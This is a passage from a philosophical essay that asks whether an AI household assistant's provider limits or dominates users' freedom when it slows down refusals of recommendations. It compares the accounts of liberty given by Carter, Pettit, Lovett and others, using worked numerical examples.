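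Carter holds that promising a reward generally increases a person's overall freedom by adding combinations of options they can take, while a credible threat generally reduces it. The strict view can therefore distinguish threats from offers without relying on what the person wants. Philosophers call proposals that combine the two throffers. For example, a provider might reduce choosing its recommended plumber to one tap while raising the time needed to choose any other from six minutes to 12. The user could then settle all ten decisions, but only two of them in their own way, down from four.

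The verdict on version C depends on what we compare it with, and the most obvious choice is what the user had before. Compared with life before the assistant, C looks exactly like E, because in both the user has gone from no complete patterns to 386. Compared with the day before the provider added the forms, C has cut the number from 1,024 to 386, whereas E had no such day. But C would have had no such day either if the assistant had come with the forms from the start, and it would be strange if a provider could avoid the charge of interference by adding its obstacles early enough.

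We might instead compare the user's options with what they would have now without the AI. If that is the old six minutes, neither C nor E makes the user worse off. But the old ways of finding a plumber may have decayed through disuse, which would make the assistant look more beneficial partly because of damage it had helped to cause. Or the user might otherwise have had a rival assistant that carried out every choice in one tap, and all 1,024 patterns would have been available. The result of the comparison would then depend as much on the market as on the provider's behaviour.

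A third baseline is what the user is owed, and Schmidt's own theory uses a baseline of this kind. He agrees that Miller's neighbour has less freedom overall once he has to pay for tomatoes, but denies that this makes him unfree to get them without paying. In Schmidt's terms, a person who lacks a freedom is unfree only if they would have had it under a better distribution of freedom that someone else could foreseeably have brought about.

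This baseline separates C from E more convincingly than the other two baselines do. The provider in C could give a large number of users more freedom by deleting the forms, though it would lose some commission. On Schmidt's account, that is a good reason to call those users unfree to refuse in one tap. In E, the answer depends on how much work it would take to speed up the other choices. Users could have a similar complaint if it took a few lines of code, but a much weaker one if it required agreements with every plumber in town.

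The difficulty is that we then have to know what people owe each other before we can say who is unfree. This reverses the order of the argument for the many writers who want freedom to help settle that question. Schmidt partly accepts this objection. He regards statements about what someone is free to do as descriptive, but statements about unfreedom as partly moral. This seems reasonable in the household case, since everyone can agree on the 386 patterns while disagreeing about whether the provider has wronged anyone.

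### The five versions

The table gives the results for a user with 24 spare minutes. The last column combines the wider view with Berlin's requirement that the interference be deliberate.

| Version | Strict view, each option alone | Strict view, options together | Wider view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user asked for the delay | All open | 386 patterns, or 1,024 if the user can cancel the delay at once | Harder to open, by the user's own choice |
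| B: imposed for the user's good | All open | 386, down from 1,024 without the forms | Less open through interference |
| C: imposed for profit | All open | 386, down from 1,024 without the forms | Less open through interference |
| D: no delay, but the provider could add one | All open | 1,024, reduced by the chance of a delay | Fully open |
| E: other choices were always slow | All open | 386, up from none before the assistant | No interference by the provider |

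In version A, Carter would say that a delay the user can't cancel reduces their freedom even though they welcome it, because what people want does not affect what they are free to do. He would not consider the request irrational, since people sometimes want protection from their own weakness of will.

Versions B and C get the same verdict in every column. For Carter, an obstacle restricts freedom to the same degree whatever the intentions behind it. Berlin reaches a similar conclusion when he sets out John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. On that view, someone who blocks every door but one, however benevolent their motive, forgets that the other person has a life of their own to live. The provider in B has not completely blocked any door, so the charge against it is milder, but its good intentions are no defence. Someone who thinks C is worse than B must be relying on something other than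 the amount of freedom each leaves, such as honesty or fairness.

Refusing takes one tap in Version D, but Carter discounts each combination of actions by the probability that someone would prevent it if the user tried it. If there is a 10% chance that the provider will add the forms tomorrow, the user can expect about 960 patterns instead of 1,024. Suppose that the provider would add the forms for anyone who started refusing often. A user who seldom refuses would never see a form and might never hear of the policy, but would already be less free. Goldwater similarly argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. But if the provider would certainly never add the forms, the user has all 1,024 patterns by Carter's method, even though the provider could still change the software whenever it liked.

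## The power to impose costs, used or unused

If the provider in version D would certainly never add the forms, the user has lost no freedom by Carter's method. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, would still call that user unfree. He supports this by extending an objection of Berlin's, and thinks anyone who accepts the objection should accept the extension.

### Adaptation and ingratiation

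Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing something they want to do. In his example, retold in Moen's *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023), locking the door of a tennis court makes a person unfree to play only if that person wants to play. Berlin objected that this view would let people free themselves by changing what they want, so a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison life. He concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through.

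Pettit adds a doorkeeper. All the doors are open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, so people who want to keep using them would do well to stay on good terms with him. If freedom were only the absence of interference, they could free themselves by flattery. Pettit finds this as hard to believe as the story about the prisoner. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes him as denying that people can become free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". The whole argument runs as follows:

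1. If people were free whenever no one interfered with the option they wanted, they could become free by no longer wanting the options that someone had blocked.
2. No one becomes free in that way.
3. So a choice is free only if every option is open, whatever the chooser happens to want.
4. If people were free whenever no one interfered with any of their options, they could become free by keeping the powerful friendly.
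5. No one becomes free in that way either.
6. So a choice is free only if every option would stay open whatever anyone else happened to want.

Anyone subject to another's uncontrolled power fails the condition in the last step, which is freedom as non-domination.

Both halves of the argument apply to Ben, the user who agrees with only five of the assistant's ten daily recommendations. In version C, he accepts eight and fills in the forms for the other two. Suppose he gradually decides that the recommended plumber is good enough, then the groceries, then the tariff, until he agrees with all ten and never sees a form. On Hobbes's view, Ben becomes freer with each preference he drops. Berlin would say he is as restricted as he was at the start, because hiring a different plumber still takes six minutes, even if his change of mind is sincere and makes him happier.

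In version D, every choice takes one tap, so Ben has no slow options to stop wanting. But suppose the provider adds the forms to any account that accepts fewer than eight recommendations in a day, and Ben knows this. He accepts three recommendations that he would rather refuse, and the forms never appear. The provider gets the same eight acceptances from him as in version C without slowing anything down. The provider has no feelings about Ben, so he stays in its favour just by keeping his number of acceptances high enough, which he would hardly call flattery. The easiest way to do that is to come to like what the assistant recommends, so ingratiation can lead back to adaptation.

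Pettit calls a power like this active control, because the provider would hinder Ben's choices if Ben refused too often. A provider that has no such rule but could write one at any time has what Pettit calls standby control. He counts both as domination. Standby control is harder to judge, because Ben has no rule to obey and perhaps no one has thought of making one.

On Pettit's view, the six minutes count as interference if the user minds them. A cost that matters to the chooser replaces an option, X, with a worse one, which he calls X-minus. A reward that the chooser can decline leaves X as it was and adds another option, X-plus. The assistant in version E therefore doesn't interfere, because it added a quick recommendation and left the old way of finding a plumber unchanged. In version D, the provider can turn X into X-minus in all ten decisions at once.

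The comparison between flattery and adaptation is the easiest part of the argument to question. The prisoner who learns to like the cell is still locked in, but the person who charms the doorkeeper does keep the doors open. Ingratiation changes what other people do, so it seems odd to say that it makes no difference to a person's freedom. Pettit can answer that it changes how the doorkeeper uses his power but not whether he has it. This will convince people who already think that the power itself is the problem, but others can reply that the doors are still open.

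### What using the power costs its holder

Almost anyone can interfere with almost anyone else. Christian List and Laura Valentini propose dropping the republican condition that the power to interfere must be uncontrolled. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, object that no one would then be free to do anything. A man's wife could stab him while he naps, and a driver could run over any pedestrian at a crossing. Likewise, anyone sitting next to the assistant's user on a train could throw the user's phone out of the window.

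Pettit avoids this result by considering the consequences for the person who interferes. His latest statement of the theory defines domination as a power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will", where earlier versions spoke of interfering with impunity. The passenger on the train would probably be arrested, so they don't dominate the user in this sense. Carter and Shnayderman find this awkward, because a stabbing takes away the victim's freedom whether or not the attacker goes to prison. Pettit's condition is more plausible as a description of power than of the harm done by using it, since someone who can interfere only by ruining their own life has little power over others.

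The provider in version D could add the forms with a small change to the software, apply it to one user or to all of them, and reverse it the next day. It has a reason to keep this power even if it has no plan to use it. Carter, drawing on the political scientist Mario Stoppino, points out that power over others is useful to people who don't yet know what they will want it for. For example, a provider that earns no commission today may want one after a bad year.

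Losing customers would make the forms more costly for the provider, but perhaps not enough to deter it from using them. Suppose the provider earns 50 cents for each acceptance and all its users are like Ben, who accepts five recommendations a day without the forms and eight with them. The forms then raise its daily income from $2.50 to $4 per user, so its total income would fall only if more than 37.5% of its users left. In the search engine experiment described earlier, about a third of Google users were too inattentive to switch even to an alternative they strongly wanted, so the provider could expect to keep many of its customers.

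A fine would have to be large or repeated. With 100,000 users, the forms would bring in an extra $150,000 a day, enough to pay a one-off $1 million fine within a week. A fine for every day the forms stayed in place would be a better deterrent, as would a contract entitling each user to compensation for each delay.

Pettit allows that social norms, the wish to be well regarded and the prospect of ostracism, as well as the law, can keep the powerful from interfering. These social pressures would restrain a provider only if people noticed what it was doing. If a provider added 30 seconds of questions each month, the questions would take six minutes longer after a year, and there might never be a day when users had much reason to protest.

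Under Simpson's Externally Controlled Will Requirement, only an outside check removes domination, so sincere good intentions are not enough. Even if the provider's founder thinks that forms insult customers, the founder can change their mind or sell the company. Pettit's theory makes an exception for an inner obstacle that truly disables someone, as a phobia might. A company's ethics policy does not qualify, because the people who wrote it can rewrite it.

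How high the cost must be is a matter of judgement. Moen explains that if freedom required perfect enforcement, no one could have it, because people often break the law and get away with it. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) use a rough criterion called the eyeball test. People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. To apply this test to a company, we can ask whether its users could refuse ten recommendations in a row, or complain about it in public, without having to think about how it might react.

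The provider must also know that it has the power. Pettit holds that people who don't realize they could interfere are, strictly speaking, unable to. Very few software companies would lack this knowledge. The user needn't know about the power. If a user learned only after cancelling the assistant that the provider could have slowed their choices, the provider would still have dominated them the whole time they used it.

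### Expected interference

In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), the philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson try to take unused power seriously without the idea of domination. They propose minimizing the interference a person can expect. For a choice between two options, A and B, this is

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B),

where P(A) is the chance that the person chooses A, and P(Int if A) is the chance that someone interferes if they do. In the household case, A might be accepting the recommended plumber and B hiring a different one. The table shows how the result changes with the user's behaviour.

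| User | P(A) | P(Int if A) | P(B) | P(Int if B) | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually accepts | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Gives up B altogether | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chooses B half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Usually accepts and keeps the provider friendly | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The provider is equally ready to interfere with the first three users. But the user who has given up on other plumbers can expect no interference, and the user who likes to choose for themselves can expect five times as much as the first user. If freedom were the absence of expected interference, the provider could make people freer by advertising the recommended plumber until nobody wanted another.

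This is the same adaptation as the prisoner's, and Pettit's objection to Hobbes applies to it with little change. The last row illustrates the other half of his argument, because the user cuts the expected interference from 0.08 to 0.01 by staying in the provider's favour. According to Simpson's notes, Pettit made his point about staying in favour with the powerful in his published reply to Goodin and Jackson and elsewhere.

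We can easily fix part of the problem by removing the formula's weights, which are the chances that the person will choose each option. The first three users then have the same figures, 0 for accepting and 0.8 for refusing, and giving up B no longer helps. But this doesn't solve the problem of ingratiation, because the friendly user has changed the provider's behaviour and not just their own.

### The price of staying in favour

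Carter and Kramer leave out the weights because they ask only how likely interference would be if the person tried to do something. They also claim to answer the problem of ingratiation by arguing that keeping the powerful friendly reduces a person's freedom.

Carter and Shnayderman borrow an image from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. Each choice of track opens some routes further on and closes others. Someone who has to please a powerful person can reach many destinations, but only by routes that include pleasing that person. Moen develops an example of Kramer's in which Barry the bully won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled for a while, then leaves him to eat it undisturbed. Moen argues that grovelling gave Ernest no new freedom, because he was free from the beginning to grovel and then eat. Barry's power took away Ernest's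 freedom to eat the apple without grovelling.

With the assistant in version D, Ben has 1,024 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal each day, or 1,048,576 over two days. Suppose the provider adds the forms tomorrow for anyone who refuses more than two recommendations today. Ben has 24 spare minutes, so if he refuses more than two today, he can't refuse more than four tomorrow. That rules out 617,584 of the two-day patterns and leaves 430,992, or 41%, even if he never refuses enough to trigger the forms.

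This is a strong reply, because it explains what is wrong with Ben's position without treating power as bad in itself. Having to please the provider is a cost that the method counts. Carter says freedom is lost as soon as the powerful person forms a firm intention to react, which may be before anyone announces a threat.

Pettit could still say that the count depends on when we make it. Tomorrow morning, Ben will have 1,024 patterns for the day if he has pleased the provider and 386 if he hasn't, so good behaviour seems to have given him some freedom. The advantage is smaller if we count further ahead, because tomorrow's refusals will affect the day after, but it doesn't disappear. A republican would deny that Ben is any freer on the mornings after he has been obedient.

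### Kindness and probability

Some people escape interference through luck, without having to please anyone. If the provider in version D has no rule about refusals and happens to be kind, Ben gives up nothing to stay in its favour, so the argument about combinations doesn't apply. In that case, Carter and Kramer have to rely on the chance that the provider will become greedy.

*How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) gives two possible reasons why someone who defends Carter and Kramer's view might reach the same verdicts as republicans. Domination and the loss of joint options could be the same thing, or they could be different things that usually occur together. If they only tend to occur together, the lucky user could be dominated without losing any options. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, whether a slave is interfered with is a matter of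 likelihood and contingent fact. Pettit thinks this can't adequately explain why slaves are unfree.

Republicans also consider probability. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible, and say that protecting someone means making the powerful less likely to interfere, whatever their inclinations. They ask how likely interference would be if the provider wanted to interfere. Carter and Kramer also take into account how likely the provider is to want to. Two imaginary providers show that these approaches can give different answers.

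| Provider | Chance that it comes to want the forms | Chance that it could then add them | Overall chance of forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, with nothing to stop it | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Greedy, but under outside control | 10% | 10% | 1% |

By Carter's method, both users can expect about 1,018 of the 1,024 patterns. Lovett and Pettit would say the customer of the greedy provider has much better protection, because that provider would usually fail if it tried.

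One practical reason to side with them is that users can more easily find out what would happen to a provider that added the forms than how likely its managers are to want to add them, and those managers may leave. But Carter and Kramer could accept this reason too, since it is a reason to distrust the 1% figure. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer's advice that people who want to make oppression unlikely should usually begin by preventing anyone from accumulating the power to oppress.

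Moen goes further and argues that the two ideals require the same institutions in practice. Legal rights that people can rely on let them pass the eyeball test and also increase the number of actions they can combine. A rule against slowing down refusals, for instance, would reduce the provider's power and secure Ben's 1,024 patterns. Moen thinks republicans would have to demand more protection than the eyeball test does to recommend anything different, and that protection would itself involve interference. For example, if an official had to approve every change to the assistant's software, the provider would find it harder to add forms, but users would also wait longer for improvements.

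In an earlier article, *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*, Moen applies a test devised by the philosopher David Chalmers to a related dispute between Pettit and the liberal philosopher John Rawls. The test is to ban the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. If two people argue about whether someone lied, and both accept that she said something false while believing it, they disagree only about the word "lie". Moen concludes that Pettit and Rawls defend the same institutions on the same grounds, so their dispute is merely verbal.

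Banning the word "free" also settles most of the dispute about version D. Both sides can agree that the provider is able to add the forms, that there is some chance it will, and that Ben would then have fewer patterns. The one remaining disagreement is about a case where the chance is zero. Pettit would still think that Ben had something to complain about, and Carter would not. According to Carter and Shnayderman, liberals have replied that such a case is highly unrealistic, and that even if it arose, there would be no reason to call the person unfree, because nothing about their situation would be precarious or frightening.

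This reply is more convincing for the assistant than for slavery. Many people feel that a slave has a complaint even against a master who would certainly never use the whip, but far fewer would feel that Ben has a complaint against a provider that would certainly never ask him to fill in a form. The difference may be due to everything else that comes with slavery. If so, the example of the kind master supports Pettit's general principle less than he supposes.

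### Could any crowd be a master?

Simpson accepts the argument from ingratiation for the sake of discussion, and tries to show that it proves too much. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can alone. In one version, the first master is ready to interfere but the other two are kind and refuse. The slave depends on those two, since either could change his mind and join the first. In another version, all three are kind. The slave is safer, because two of them would have to turn against him, but he still has reason to keep them friendly. If the need for ingratiation shows that someone is unfree, he is unfree in both versions.

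Simpson adds that everyone is in a similar position, because a large enough group of people acting together could harm any of us. He gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well. If all the villagers have come to reject caste, the man no longer even thinks about being attacked. But only their convictions stop them from attacking him, and Pettit does not accept convictions as protection. It seems to follow that the villagers still dominate him, and that no one who lives among other people can be free.

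Republicans can't simply deny that people who have never acted together have any power, because they rely on citizens' readiness to resist the government to keep it in check. In a well-run democracy, citizens seldom use that power. Simpson concludes that if citizens have enough power to control the state, they also have enough to dominate any individual.

In reply, Lovett and Pettit explain what a group needs before it can act. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of them could attack her if they worked together. But even two willing neighbours would need to know that the other was willing, and would need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Sounding out a stranger about an assault is risky, so most would-be attackers never learn of one another. They might become able to attack her, but they aren't yet, so they don't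 dominate her.

A group that already meets these conditions, however, can dominate someone without acting. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells the newcomer to leave, the others will help enforce the demand. They dominate the Black customer even if no one speaks. By contrast, the shared understanding that lets citizens resist an abusive government does not prepare them to attack a particular person.

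This answer is convincing about joggers but less so about Simpson's three masters, who could easily talk to one another. Lovett and Pettit admit that a slave might have good reason to fear such a group before it could act, but they say the slave would be responding to the probability that the masters will acquire a power, not to a power they already have. Probability thus matters more in their theory than the slogan about unused power suggests. Moen adds that the norms that stop people from ganging up can change, so everyone's freedom still depends partly on what other people want.

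Even if Simpson is right, the provider in version D has no less power over its users. His objection would only mean that their situation is more common. For example, all the plumbers in town could agree to make customers spend six minutes filling in forms, so perhaps they dominated everyone with a leaking tap before the assistant existed. Lovett and Pettit's answer explains why this seems wrong: the plumbers have no plan, and none knows whether the others would join in.

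The provider does not depend on such luck. It is a corporation, which Lovett and Pettit classify as a group agent, a group organized to form common purposes and carry them out over time. Its programmers could all refuse to write the forms, but managers make the decisions, and the prospect of promotion or dismissal persuades most employees to go along. Its power is limited in a different way, because a company's purposes cover only part of life. For example, the provider can slow down Ben's search for a plumber but has no say over whom he marries.

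### Three kinds of provider

Version D doesn't specify what the provider would do with its power, and the theories disagree more about some possibilities than others. The table assumes that nothing outside the company would stop it from adding the forms.

| What the provider would do | Goodin and Jackson's formula | Carter and Kramer, as Moen develops their view | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the forms for anyone who refuses often | Little or no expected interference for users who seldom refuse | Less free, including users who never see a form | Dominated |
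| Possibly add them for everyone, with a 1% chance | Slight expected interference for users who sometimes refuse | Slightly less free | Dominated |
| Never add them, although it could | No expected interference | No loss of freedom | Dominated |

Goodin and Jackson's formula gives the least convincing result in the first row, where a user can reduce the expected interference to zero by obeying. Carter and Kramer avoid that mistake. They agree with Pettit that something is wrong in the case of the first two kinds of provider, but disagree with him about how much. Their objection is strongest against his verdict on the provider that would never add the forms.

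Few users could be sure that they were dealing with such a provider. A company that can raise its income from $2.50 to $4 per user with a software update has a standing reason to do so, and the people who resist it today may not be in charge next year. The philosophical disagreement about a zero chance of interference therefore matters less in practice than its prominence in the literature suggests. It mainly affects how a provider can answer a complaint. Carter and Kramer would treat a long record of leaving users alone as relevant evidence that interference is less likely, while Pettit would say it shows only that the provider has been kind.

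His own allowance for trivial penalties may help the provider more than his critics' arguments do, but it applies more easily to power over one decision than to power over ten a day. A provider that controls the software could also make the forms longer.

The kind of decision matters too. Pettit says that the domination of a choice may always be bad in some respect, but that it becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, getting material resources and entering into contracts. Running a household probably belongs on that list, but choosing a brand of yoghurt hardly does. Few people would need to worry about a provider that could slow down only the choice of yoghurt. It would be more serious if the provider could also delay a dentist's appointment for someone in pain,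 or demand six minutes of answers from someone with a burst pipe who didn't want the plumber it recommended.

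## Whether the system, its provider or no one dominates

When Ben refuses a recommendation, the software automatically shows him a form, without any employee of the provider deciding to do so. This is awkward for republicans because Pettit defines domination as a relation between agents, who can act intentionally, so a storm can't dominate someone even if it ruins their plans. If the assistant isn't an agent either, then either the people behind it dominate Ben or no one does.

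### Replacing officials with software

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation can reduce domination. They focus mainly on government officials, who use their own judgement about matters such as bail, immigration and police searches. An officer may search someone only on "reasonable suspicion", but that phrase is vague and courts often defer to the officer's reading of it. Sparks and Jayaram think a citizen is therefore subject to the officer's will, even if the rule was democratically adopted and the citizen can appeal.

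They give three reasons for replacing this kind of judgement with software. An automated system has no will or intentions, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone. It also applies its rules without discretion, so people can know in advance what they must do and plan around it. And how people are treated doesn't depend on a decision-maker's mood or on whether they have shown enough respect.

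A comparison with a human concierge shows the appeal. If Ben's ten daily decisions went through a concierge who kept some customers waiting for six minutes and served generous tippers at once, Ben would have good reason to tip. Software that requires six minutes from everyone removes that reason.

One objection is that software only carries out its designer's wishes. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a general rule set in advance is still better than a fresh decision in every case. Suppose the provider in version D publishes its rule about accepting eight recommendations a day. Ben is then better off than if a manager reviewed his account each evening, because he knows what is required and has no one to flatter, but he still has to accept the eight recommendations.

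Sparks and Jayaram recognize that many republicans would want more than this, so they add three conditions. The people's representatives, or those they delegate to, should put the system in place. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and the system should base them only on factors that everyone can accept as relevant. A bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan fails all three conditions if customers have no say in how it is run, they cannot challenge a refusal, and the criteria serve only the bankers' interests.

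The household assistant's provider in version C is in much the same position as the bank. Its users didn't elect it, and they couldn't be expected to accept a commission as a reason for wasting their time. A town council could run a similar assistant that met the conditions, but Sparks and Jayaram's argument would still be weaker there than it is for police searches, because it depends on the software replacing an official's discretion. Before the assistant existed, no one had discretion over which plumber Ben hired.

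### The people behind the software

Hamilton regards his argument as complementary to theirs, because they set out the conditions under which automation would reduce domination and he describes commercial systems that don't meet those conditions. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid what an advertising system might do.

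It is hard to say who dominates this man. Nobody at the advertising company wants to ruin his proposal, and probably nobody there knows about it. Only deliberate interference counts, so Hamilton himself sees nothing unjust in unknowingly taking another passenger's favourite seat on a train. The ring advertisements look like the same kind of accident. Version C is a clearer case because the provider added the forms to discourage refusals.

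Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, places the power with the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, as distinct from the "affected", who include its direct and indirect users and society more broadly. The shapers' power is uncontrolled for three reasons: they make the decisions that affect everyone else, the systems can be so opaque that no one can properly account for what they do, and wider social arrangements leave the affected poorly placed to object.

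More than one party may shape a person's choices. If a landlord installed the assistant in a block of flats, the landlord might be able to switch the forms on, while the developer could lengthen them in every building at once. A tenant would then have two parties to worry about, and each could blame the other for the delay.

Opacity also complicates Sparks and Jayaram's argument. A decision that no one can explain may owe little to any one person's will, which they would count as an advantage. For Maas, opacity makes those who shape the system harder to hold to account. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge the related problem that designers can say they did not foresee what their system would do. People can criticize an automated decision, but it makes little sense to resent the machine, and the humans responsible may be too remote to feel anyone's resentment.

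### Intermediaries that people will not give up

The provider also has power over people other than the assistant's users. Seth Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries give those who run them power over the people they connect, and also change how much power those people have over one another. Suppose Ben values his time at $36 an hour and has no preference between two plumbers who charge the same. The recommended plumber could charge up to $3.60 more before Ben would be better off filling in the forms. A plumber whom the assistant never recommends might lose most of his customers, even though he is still on the list.

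Over time, many such dealings can change a whole trade. If almost all bookings came through assistants, plumbers might stop answering their own phones, and it would be harder to book one without an assistant.

Seth Lazar contrasts the power of algorithmic intermediaries with that of ordinary laws. A driver can usually park illegally and risk a fine, but an intermediary determines what people can do through it, so they can refuse only if its designers have provided a way. Languages and social norms also shape what people can do, but they change slowly and no one controls them. A human go-between such as Iago, who turns Othello against his wife, can adapt to each person but can manipulate only a few. Algorithmic intermediaries can adapt to individuals and still reach billions of people. Their owners can also change them easily, as Lazar illustrates with Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's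 News Feed so that politically polarizing posts spread less.

He argues that people benefit too much from such systems to give them up, and that the harms they cause do not warrant banning them. Intermediaries can also protect users from one another, for instance by removing a plumber who takes deposits and never turns up. Since someone will hold this power, we have to ask what would justify it.

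Seth Lazar thinks that, besides weighing benefits against harms, we need to know whether those in charge follow proper procedures and whether they have any right to be in charge. He thinks the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about what people may post, often seem reasonable and procedurally impeccable. But the board gets its authority from a decision the company made by itself. Similarly, the provider in version B may offer healthier groceries, but no one asked it to look after its users' diets.

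Even if people will not give up intermediaries, it doesn't follow that they accept the power that comes with them. Ben may keep the assistant because it saves him time and still object to the forms. Seth Lazar does not base his argument on non-domination. He understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, and thinks that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. Pettit could reply that republicans want power to be controlled, not eliminated. If so, the two disagree less in practice, because both would want users to be able to hold the provider to account.

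### Domination without a dominator

Suppose every provider adds forms, because users expect their assistants to be free and commissions are the only way to pay for them. Any company that removed its forms would go out of business. Ben could switch providers, but he would still face six minutes of questions, and each company could truthfully say that it had little choice.

Some republicans would call this structural domination, meaning that people are unfree because of how a society or market is arranged. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch makes this argument about work. If one group owns everything needed to produce goods, everyone else has to work for some owner, even if they can leave any particular one. Gourevitch says that such workers assent to their jobs but do not truly consent. He also argues that a slave in ancient Rome had "many masters", because other people maintained the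 institutions that kept him a slave.

Frank Lovett uses an imaginary island to defend the view that domination requires a dominator. A few masters on the island dominate many slaves, until the masters repent and sail away. The former slaves may still be malnourished, but Lovett argues that the domination has ended because no one is left who could interfere with them.

Suppose the assistant's provider goes bankrupt and its staff leave, but the software keeps running for another year on prepaid servers. Ben still spends six minutes on each refusal. Lovett would presumably say that the forms are now like the islanders' malnourishment, a harm that has outlasted the power that caused it. This seems right, since Ben has no one left to please and nothing he does will lengthen the forms.

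The island is a less effective reply to Gourevitch, however, because all the masters leave at once and no one remains to enforce slavery. In the market for assistants, if one provider went bankrupt, Ben would just move to another. Gourevitch's account explains why that would make so little difference. But someone who agrees with Lovett can accept this explanation and add that the new provider dominates Ben just as the old one did.

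Dorothea Gädeke's view departs further from Pettit's. In an example that Sparks and Jayaram discuss, an armed mugger in a sexist society could overpower anyone in a park, but he would face effective punishment only if he attacked a man. Gädeke argues that women in this society face systemic domination, whether or not a mugger comes along. Sparks and Jayaram accept that if she is right, removing human wills from decisions brings no special gain in freedom. For instance, if an assistant required forms only from people in public housing, it would treat them as less trustworthy than their neighbours, even if nobody remembered who wrote the rule.

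These disagreements arise partly because unjust power relations vary widely and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, theorists disagree about which of them a theory of domination most needs to explain. With software, there is a practical reason to look beyond the structure to whoever controls it. Seth Lazar points out that algorithmic intermediaries have owners who can change them, while it is often hard to say who could change an economic system or a language. Competition may explain why a provider keeps its forms, but the provider could still delete them.

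### Ten small powers

If the provider holds the power, that power may matter even when each decision it imposes is small. Tom O'Shea, in *Disability and Domination*, coined the term "micro-domination" for a power to impose decisions that are each too minor to take to court, but that together have a major effect on someone's life. He quotes Darby Penney, an intermittent psychiatric patient, who said that most of the interference she experienced was in everyday matters such as when to eat, when to use the telephone and whom to spend time with. O'Shea argues that even mealtimes are a subject for political philosophy, because "countless smaller tributaries" can threaten freedom as much as a few major channels.

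John Danaher applies the idea to software in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018). He describes a day when one app wakes him, another chooses his news, a third reminds him to go for a run and a fourth tells him where to turn. People can ignore such prompts, but he argues that opting out altogether is harder than it seems. He cites Janet Vertesi, an expert on data collection who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She avoided paying by card for anything related to the baby, and cut off an uncle on Facebook after he mentioned the pregnancy in a private message. When her husband tried to buy enough gift cards to pay for a stroller, he found a notice that the shop had to report excessive purchases to the authorities.

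O'Shea's psychiatric patients depend on the same staff for meals, telephone calls and visitors, whereas Danaher's alarm and map may come from unrelated companies, so no one necessarily has power over his whole day. The household assistant is closer to the hospital in this respect, because one provider can slow down all ten decisions.

Ten decisions a day at six minutes each take 365 hours a year, or about nine 40-hour weeks. Few people would spend that long on the forms, so the table also shows two more realistic cases.

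| User | Refusals a day | Hours on forms in a year | Value at $36 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, in version C | 2 | 73 | $2,628 |
| Someone who uses all 24 spare minutes | 4 | 146 | $5,256 |
| Someone who refuses everything | 10 | 365 | $13,140 |

Ben's 73 hours are only part of the burden the forms place on him. He also accepts three recommendations a day that he would rather refuse, or 1,095 a year. In version D, the provider could impose forms on all 3,650 of the year's decisions.

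A large total doesn't prove much by itself. Brushing one's teeth for four minutes a day takes over 24 hours a year but makes no one less free. Critics can also say that counting small powers makes domination too common to be worth worrying about. The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls this the problem of "cheap domination". If someone owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles, the neighbours may try to stay on good terms with the owner, but it would be odd to say that the owner dominates them.

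In *Micro-domination*, the political theorist Orlando Lazar (2021) gives three replies. First, it can be hard to tell a trivial power from one that is part of something serious, so excluding trivial cases risks excluding serious ones. Second, it is not absurd to call some domination unimportant. Lazar imagines well-paid bankers who dress like their boss and laugh at his jokes in the hope of a bigger bonus. The boss may well dominate them, but there are more urgent problems. Third, people have often been wrong about which relationships are harmless. Earlier republicans protested against treating citizens like slaves, or men like women, while seeing nothing wrong with how slaves and women were treated.

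The first reply is the most persuasive, and Orlando Lazar supports it with the example of an employer who can give a factory worker the most repetitive tasks each week. A week of these tasks does no lasting harm, but a career of them causes injury. An inspector who considered each week separately would never find anything wrong. Similarly, someone who reviewed the assistant's forms one at a time might approve all 3,650 of them. Users also have little reason to object to any single form, since complaining would probably take longer than filling it in.

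Each of the assistant's forms can also become a greater burden as their number grows. The fifth refusal of the day cuts into sleep or work, although its form is no longer than the first four. The user would be just as short of time if ten unrelated companies each required one form, but none of those companies could take up the whole hour, whereas the assistant's provider can.

Danaher also worries that people might become oversensitive to small intrusions and lose the efficiency that algorithms provide. His later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* (2020), argues that algorithmic governance can free people as well as enslave them. In version C, though, the provider could delete the forms and still keep the recommended plumber one tap away.

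### An assistant with aims of its own

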